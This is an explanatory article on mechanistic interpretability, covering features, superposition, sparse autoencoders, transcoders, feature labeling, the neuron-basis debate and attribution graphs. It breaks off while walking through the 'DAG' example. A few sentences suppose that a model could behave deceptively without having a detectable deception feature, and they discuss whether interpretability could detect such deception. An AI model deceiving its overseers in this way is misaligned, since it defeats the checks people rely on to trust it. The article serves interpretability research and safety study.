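# Finding Features Inside Language Models, and What It Means When None Is Found

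## Features, activations and why a concept is hard to see in a model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it automatically, so its builders do not know in advance how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the model's internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives safety as a main reason for this work. Tests of a model's outputs cover only some inputs, and the model may behave differently on the rest.

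Much of the field's effort goes into finding features, the parts of a model's internal activity that stand for concepts such as Texas, rhyme or deception. A feature for Texas might be active, for example, when a model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly continues it with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin), but we can't tell from the output alone whether the model does the same. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose the prompt as their introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for this reason.

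### From text to activations

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If each word and the colon count as one token, the Dallas prompt has ten tokens. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Nearly all current language models use this design, which is called the transformer.

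The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), so the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

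where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers wrote. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position are its activations.

Attention moves information between positions. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last token, "is", and the starting vector there holds nothing about Dallas. Each attention layer contains several heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, which determine where it reads from. It separately applies a fixed linear map to what it reads, which determines what it carries across. One head might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and carry over information about the state, while another reads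 from "capital". Knowing that a head reads from "Dallas" is therefore not enough to tell what it copies.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each one. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of this list are the neurons. The MLP then maps the list back down to the stream's size and adds the result to the stream. Barez and colleagues note that MLPs often recall facts, so a step from Dallas to Texas could plausibly happen in one. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

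### Concepts as directions

If the model does pass through Texas on its way to Austin, something in the activations should differ between this prompt and the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The usual guess about what differs is the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

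$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

Here $\phi_1$ might be the direction for Texas and $\alpha_1$ the strength with which Texas is present. One can measure a concept by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation, and add the concept by adding its direction to the activation. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It also suits the model's architecture, since a layer applies a linear map to the stream and can pick out a direction in a single step.

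Barez and colleagues define a feature strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour with respect to it. Under this definition, researchers must do a good deal of testing before they can call something a feature. More loosely and more commonly, the word means any direction or unit that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. The survey also allows for concepts that a model reuses across many contexts but that have no name in any human language, so searching from a list of English words would not find them.

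Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, including directions found for sentiment, refusal, latitude and many other features. The strong form has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is hardly a hypothesis, because no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" features. They want each claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

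A small model that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello illustrates why a concept can be hard to see. The researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from activations, to read the state of the board. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. Someone who tried only the first kind of probe could have reported in good faith that the model had no clean linear representation of the board.

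### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron would deserve the label "blue" if it were strongly active on the word "blue", near zero elsewhere, and pushed the output towards blue things when somebody raised its activation. Some neurons in image models come close to this, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. One neuron in a small language model responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. There is even less reason to expect each number in the residual stream to represent one concept. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates have no special status.

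Some apparent polysemanticity comes from the way researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used ambiguous words as inputs to examine neurons that score as polysemantic on standard measures. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron shared a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses may just be responding to the spelling. But that figure applies only to ambiguous words, and shared spelling doesn't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean and HTTP.

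### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks whose features they had chosen (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

Take three concepts that rarely occur together, say Texas, chess and Korean text, and only two dimensions to keep them in. Three directions at right angles will not fit in a plane. The best arrangement for three equally important features is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120° apart:

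- Texas: (1, 0)
- chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Korean text: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. The −0.5 is the overlap, and the false reading it causes is called interference. Reading each concept by its dot product gives the following readings.

| Present in the text | Activation | Texas reading | Chess reading | Korean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
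| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Texas and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only Texas is present, a ReLU removes the two negative readings and the answer is exactly right. When two concepts are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text that contains none of them. If the two coordinates were neurons, both would be polysemantic, since the first changes for all three concepts and the second for two.

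This trade-off is worthwhile when concepts are sparse. If each of the three appears independently in one text in a hundred, a text about Texas has about a 2% chance of containing at least one of the other two. When the small networks had two dimensions for five features of varying importance, and those features were often present, they kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, the network kept them all, arranged as a regular pentagon.

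More dimensions make the overlaps much smaller. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known bound: among $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

For three vectors in two dimensions this comes to 0.5, so the triangle is the best possible arrangement. For very many vectors it approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The same authors looked at four families of open models and found that the average squared overlap between the vectors for output tokens shrinks roughly as $1/m$, much as their theory predicts. Those vectors had to overlap, since a vocabulary of over fifty thousand tokens shares a few thousand dimensions. The result is weaker evidence about abstract concepts deep inside the model, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large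 models. Neurons can also become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

If the hypothesis is right, the number of features could be enormous. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, provided that only a few features are active at once. They also prove that storing features as directions is easier than reading them back with a linear probe. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed if any method of reading is allowed, and roughly quadruples them if the method must be linear. A layer could thus store a concept as a direction that no linear probe recovers cleanly. Some of the interference between features is negative, as in the triangle, and makes a concept look weaker than it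 is.

To list a model's features, a researcher has to find an unknown and perhaps very large number of overlapping directions, and no single neuron identifies any of them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders and related methods to try to learn these directions from the model's activations.

### Ability, representation and use

Three claims about a model are easy to confuse: that it can do something, that it represents a concept, and that it uses that representation on a given prompt.

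Outputs settle the first question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin", so it can produce the answer. A failure would have been weaker evidence, because another wording might have worked. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The right answer also does not show that the model represents Texas along the way, because the model might have memorised a similar sentence.

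To say that a model represents a concept is to make a claim about what its activations contain, which researchers usually test with a probe. A model can have an ability even when researchers can't find the corresponding representation. Lee and colleagues describe work on models that had learned two relations well, country to capital and company to chief executive. The researchers found a linear map from the first item to the second for country and capital, but none for company and chief executive. The models therefore hold the second relation in some form, but not the form the method looks for. Barez and colleagues report a more radical argument from some researchers, that a feature may not exist as a separate object and that what looks like one may emerge from many interacting parts of the computation. If so, a model could behave deceptively without containing a deception feature.

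It is harder to show that a model uses information than that its activations contain it, since information can be present without affecting the output. A probe that detects Texas shows only that the information is present. Testing for use requires changing the representation and observing what the model does. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas on the Dallas prompt, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed a group of features that promotes saying a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. Then they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from the Oakland version of the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a Texas step matters on this prompt, but it doesn't show what happens on others. Even on this prompt, they found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside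 the two-step route.

All of these successes began with finding a feature, which is evidence that the concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in 2022 that a full list of features would also let researchers check that a given feature does not exist. They doubted that this would be the right check for deception, since a model that represents the world well should represent deception too. They thought it would be more useful to show that such features play no part in certain computations. Nobody has a full list for a large language model, so a search that finds nothing is ambiguous. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, they found features for the coming rhyme word, active before the line began, in about half of the poems. In the other half, they suggested, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tool may have had no features for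 the planned words.

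## How sparse dictionaries extract features

A sparse dictionary, the tool that may have lacked features for Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes, is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, using only a few at a time. This suits superposition, which works only if few concepts are present at once. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features.

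### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

An SAE takes in one activation $x$ and returns an approximation of it. The encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The dot product measures how far the activation points along the feature's encoder vector $w_i$. A negative bias $b_i$ works as a threshold, because the ReLU removes anything still below zero after the addition. The decoder then adds up the features' directions $d_i$, each scaled by its strength, and a constant vector:

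$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these vectors and biases to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$ because without it, training could halve every strength, double every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty. Researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much error they accept in exchange for fewer active features, but they never supply a list of concepts.

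The triangle of directions for Texas (1, 0), chess (−0.5, 0.87) and Korean text (−0.5, −0.87) makes a dictionary small enough to work through by hand. Each direction serves as both encoder and decoder vector, with a bias of −0.1, no constant vector and $\lambda = 0.2$. A text about Texas has the activation (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding the bias gives 0.9, −0.6 and −0.6, and the ReLU leaves 0.9, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the loss is 0.19. The same steps give the other rows. The last row uses a dictionary without the Korean feature.

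| Text | Activation | Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | Texas 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Texas and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | Texas 0.4, chess 0.4 | (0.2, 0.35) | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| a faint trace of Texas | (0.1, 0) | none | (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Korean, with no Korean feature | (−0.5, −0.87) | none | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The strength of 0.9 in the top row gives the lowest loss, because a strength of 1 would remove the error but raise the loss to 0.20. The same trade-off works against faint concepts. Omitting the trace of Texas adds 0.01 to the loss and reproducing it in full would add 0.02, so a well-trained dictionary misses it. In the Korean row, the whole activation ends up in the reconstruction error, and a researcher looking at the active features would see nothing. The encoder fails on the text about Texas and chess.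 Strengths of 1 and 1 would reproduce the activation exactly at a loss of 0.40, but the overlap between the two directions lowers both readings.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. This would restore Texas to full strength in the top row, but a threshold high enough to suppress noise would still remove the faint trace.

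In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it is inactive on all of ten million sample tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, which had one million features, and about 65% in the largest, which had 34 million. That leaves roughly 12 million features in the largest dictionary that were active at least once, although a feature could also be counted as dead because its concept is too rare to appear in the sample.

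### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder keeps the encoder, the decoder and the penalty, and changes only the target. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to take the input of an MLP and reproduce its output:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

An SAE feature represents something present in an activation, whereas a transcoder feature represents a piece of computation, because its encoder vector determines which inputs activate it and its decoder vector is what the layer then writes to the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so researchers can calculate how much one feature directly contributes to another in a later layer at the same token. They multiply the earlier feature's strength by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The strength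 depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to see which vocabulary tokens feed directly into a feature of GPT-2 small. For one feature the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests European surnames, mostly Polish ones. They also checked whether transcoder features are harder to understand than SAE features. They shuffled 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and looked at the texts that most activated each one, without knowing which tool it came from. They saw a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to rank the tools.

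The change of target affects what a search can find. If a concept is present in the residual stream but doesn't affect a particular MLP's output, that layer's transcoder can omit it without making the reconstruction less accurate.

A crosscoder stays closer to the SAE, but one set of features reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. Its encoder adds up evidence from all of them,

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell w_i^{\ell} \cdot x^{\ell} + b_i\Big)$$

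and each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer. If a model carries Texas through ten layers, ten SAEs would each need a Texas feature and somebody would have to match them up. A crosscoder can manage with one. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once, such as the same model before and after further training, by running the same texts through both. A feature whose decoder vector is close to zero for one model is a candidate for a concept that only the other represents. The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues use for their tracing, likewise spans layers, but it reproduces MLP outputs.

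### How a feature gets its name

Training produces numbered features without names. Templeton and colleagues named number 31164353 in their largest dictionary the Golden Gate Bridge feature after examining the 20 texts in a large collection that activated it most strongly. The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so the name describes the feature's strong activations better than its weak ones.

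A feature's effect on the output gives another clue to its meaning. Multiplying its decoder vector by the model's final matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature promotes most. This is most informative in late layers, where many features mainly promote a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues found features in the middle layers more abstract and harder to label, and sometimes looked at which other features these were connected to.

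Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers give the evidence to a language model and ask for a description. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one from the open model Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-4o mini described as "references to prominent individuals named John", especially religious or historical ones. The site also shows a labelling model's working notes on a less clear feature, which might mark the beginning of a sentence or a point in time. Many of the tokens this feature promotes are gibberish. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

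### Where names go wrong

Arithmetic is a rare case where researchers can check a feature's name against every input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, as in 36 + 59. When they had seen it only in ordinary texts, they had thought it was a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what followed it in those texts. But such a feature would also be active on 7 + 8.

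They made many mistakes like this one. They also had trouble telling apart features that track the size of a sum with different precision. Someone searching the first set of labels for a step that combines 6 and 9 would have found nothing, even though the dictionary had a feature for it. They expected labels to be much worse for something like refusal, where no one can plot all the cases.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, looked for labelling failures across a whole dictionary, an SAE with 16,384 features trained on the open model Gemma 2 9B. Three language models wrote descriptions of every feature. Three experts then each spent about two hours judging features by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the rest of the dictionary. Depending on the expert, 45–51% of features were judged to be well explained and 43–46% to have no coherent pattern. In the remaining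 5–9% or so, nearly all of the failures were descriptions that left out something the texts had in common, such as a word fragment or a topic.

These percentages are rough because each expert reached a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred features, and the classifier was much less accurate than the experts. Against a reference set of 233 features, the experts' labels had F1 scores of 0.60–0.65, where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's had 0.23–0.29. A reader can also miss a real pattern. One expert rejected the description "missing" for a feature and later noticed that its texts expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted".

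Even accurate descriptions can mislead someone searching for a feature. In the same dictionary, one feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions were accurate, and the gap became visible only when an expert compared the two features. The opposite risk is naming something that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

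### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error, its average number of active features, and how accurate the descriptions of its features are. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7% and 235 active features per token. Researchers also commonly replace the model's real activations with the dictionary's output and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

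None of these is recall, the share of the concepts present that the dictionary detects. Measuring recall requires a list of concepts known to be present. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged having no gold standard for a dictionary's quality and used the training loss as a proxy.

Reconstruction error gives most weight to strong and frequent concepts. In the table above, the squared error is 0.01 both when the dictionary detects Texas and when it misses the faint trace. A concept that appears on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the dictionary misses it every time. Measuring the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction inserted doesn't solve this. Bushnaq (2024) suggested in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary could capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.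 Even a small rise can mean a much weaker model. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

The number of active features measures how compact the decomposition is. Raising $\lambda$ lowers this number, but it also makes the dictionary drop more weakly present concepts.

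Automated interpretability scores test the descriptions. Kim and colleagues used three:

- For the detection score, a language model receives a description and has to tell texts that activate the feature from random texts that don't.
- For the fuzz score, it has to tell correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones.
- The embedding score needs no judge. It compares the description with each text by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise what a sentence means.

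All three start from features the dictionary already has, so a concept without a feature is left out of the average. A feature can also get a high detection score when it covers only part of a concept. Suppose a Texas feature is active on only half of the texts that mention Texas. Every text that activates it is about Texas, while random texts rarely are, so the description "Texas" gets an excellent score. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by scores alone, 58% of the features labeled noisy in the reference set passed as well explained.

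The check that Templeton and colleagues ran on the Golden Gate Bridge feature has a similar limit. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about a thousand of the feature's activations, and the strong ones all fitted the name. This is good evidence that the bridge is present when the feature is strongly active, but measuring how often the feature is inactive when the bridge is present would require starting from texts about the bridge.

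### Are dictionaries needed?

A dictionary misses some features and introduces reconstruction error because it is a separate network trained to imitate the original model. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers could study the model's own neurons instead.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata argues that the apparently unrelated things a neuron responds to mostly developed from one original job. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two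 related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated that vector into words with the J-lens, a linear map made by averaging Jacobians (tables of derivatives) over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. These results are compatible with a neuron being active on very different texts,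 provided that it writes the same thing each time.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, published in November. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy against random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching it off. The 95% comes from the same kind of test as the detection score, so it too provides little information about coverage.

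inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied two and a half weeks later with results from 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. Their number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model Goodfire had tested, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once one counts a shared expert that is always on and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Neurons may be readable one at a time and still be too many to read.

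In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues directly compared neurons with transcoder features on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability. For the neurons, they zeroed all those below a threshold and tested a range of thresholds. The transcoders did substantially better on every measure. The transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku also use 235 features per token, far fewer than the neuron counts for Gemma 3, though the models differ and the dictionary leaves over a fifth of the MLP output unexplained.

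*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes instead that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Part of the evidence comes from narrow tasks, where a small set of neurons may be enough even if ordinary text needs many. About a hundred neurons controlled whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. For prompts like the Dallas one, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. Results in safety applications are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods. Neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

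Neurons have one clear advantage over a dictionary when someone is searching for a concept. Their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so none of it is lost to reconstruction error. But neurons also have to be named. Shone and Dunlap found one in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention John.

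## How an attribution graph traces a model's steps on one prompt

A dictionary can list the features that are active on a text but doesn't show how the model got from one to another. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues published a method for tracing these connections, which they developed on a small research model with 18 layers. The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. The graph's nodes include the active features, and the arrows between nodes, called edges, show how much each node added to or subtracted from another. Lindsey and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their findings on the Dallas prompt and the rhyming poems came from these graphs.

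### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs make tracing hard, because everything an MLP reads passes together through thousands of neurons and a nonlinear function. The method therefore begins by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a dictionary that reproduces the outputs of all the MLPs. It has a set of features for each layer $\ell$, and these read the residual stream $x^\ell$ as an ordinary transcoder's features do:

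$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is one feature's encoder vector, and $a^\ell$ lists the features' strengths. The difference from an ordinary transcoder lies in the output. A feature has one decoder vector for its own layer and another for every later layer, so the reconstruction of an MLP's output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

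$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If $c$ and the length of this joined vector are both 1, doubling a feature's strength from 2 to 4 raises its penalty only from 0.96 to 1.00 (times $\lambda$), so the penalty does little to shrink strong features. Doubling the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the penalty, so it still pushes faint features toward zero.

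Training takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 2. They estimated about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

They accept this drawback because models often amplify the same signal in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer steps where a missing feature can break the path. But the CLT can also hide steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT graph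 doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT graph misdescribes the computation.

### Making the copy match on one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. With the 18-layer model's largest dictionary, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. This dictionary had 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary. An error of 11.5% can still change half of these predictions because features in later layers are computed from a residual stream that earlier errors have already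 altered, so the errors compound.

A copy that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to how the original reached its own. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the weights that determine where each head reads from. They also record its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the stream to keep its size under control. The local model uses these recorded values and doesn't recalculate them. At each layer and token position, it then adds whatever the CLT got wrong:

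$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

Since $\hat{y}^\ell + e^\ell = y^\ell$, every activation and output now matches the original exactly. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies the same correction to GPT-2 small.

The exact match is not evidence that the features are right. Even a dictionary with no features would give an exact match, because every MLP output would count entirely as error. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge elsewhere. Only interventions on the original model can show whether that model takes the same steps as the local one.

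The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that also kept errors as nodes, and uses SAE features to trace how two small models make verbs agree with their subjects. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced the models' performance on this task, so the errors in those SAEs held information that the models needed.

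### Why the edges add up

In the original model, doubling a feature's strength could change where an attention head reads from, which would make the feature's effect on later layers hard to predict. Once the attention pattern is fixed, the head only applies a linear map and multiplies by a fixed weight, so doubling the feature doubles its contribution to the head's output. Fixing the normalisation denominators makes normalisation linear too, and the CLT's features replace the nonlinear MLPs. With these changes, everything between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition.

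A feature's total input, before its threshold applies, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge is the source's activation $a_s$ times a virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$. The virtual weight is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's input on this prompt:

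$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. $J$ is a Jacobian that describes how a vector written at the source's position reaches the target's position, with attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs held fixed. The vector can stay in the residual stream or move between positions through attention heads, and $J$ adds up all these routes. Attention patterns differ between prompts, so the virtual weight does too.

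Suppose a feature that promotes the output "DAG" has a threshold of 1 and receives three edges. The numbers are made up.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature for "starts with DA" | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| feature for "third letter is G" | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| feature for lower-case text | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The inputs add up to 1.5, which is above the threshold, so the JumpReLU leaves the sum unchanged and the feature's activation is 1.5. Without the 0.6 from the G feature, the sum would be 0.9, which is below the threshold, and the activation would be zero. The edges add up exactly to the feature's input, but they match its activation only when that input is above the threshold.

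Freezing makes it unnecessary to find the edges by switching off each active feature in turn and rerunning the model, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*. One backward pass, the procedure that calculates derivatives during training, gives all the edges into a target. Marks and colleagues had to approximate the effects in their graphs, but the edges in a transcoder graph are exact, though only for the local replacement model.

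### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with a prompt about an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG)". The model's tokenizer marks capitals with a separate token, so "DAG" is a single token and one graph can explain all three letters.

Besides features and error nodes, the graph has a node for the starting vector, or embedding, of each token in the prompt, and nodes for the candidate outputs. Read backwards from "DAG", the strongest structure consists of three paths:

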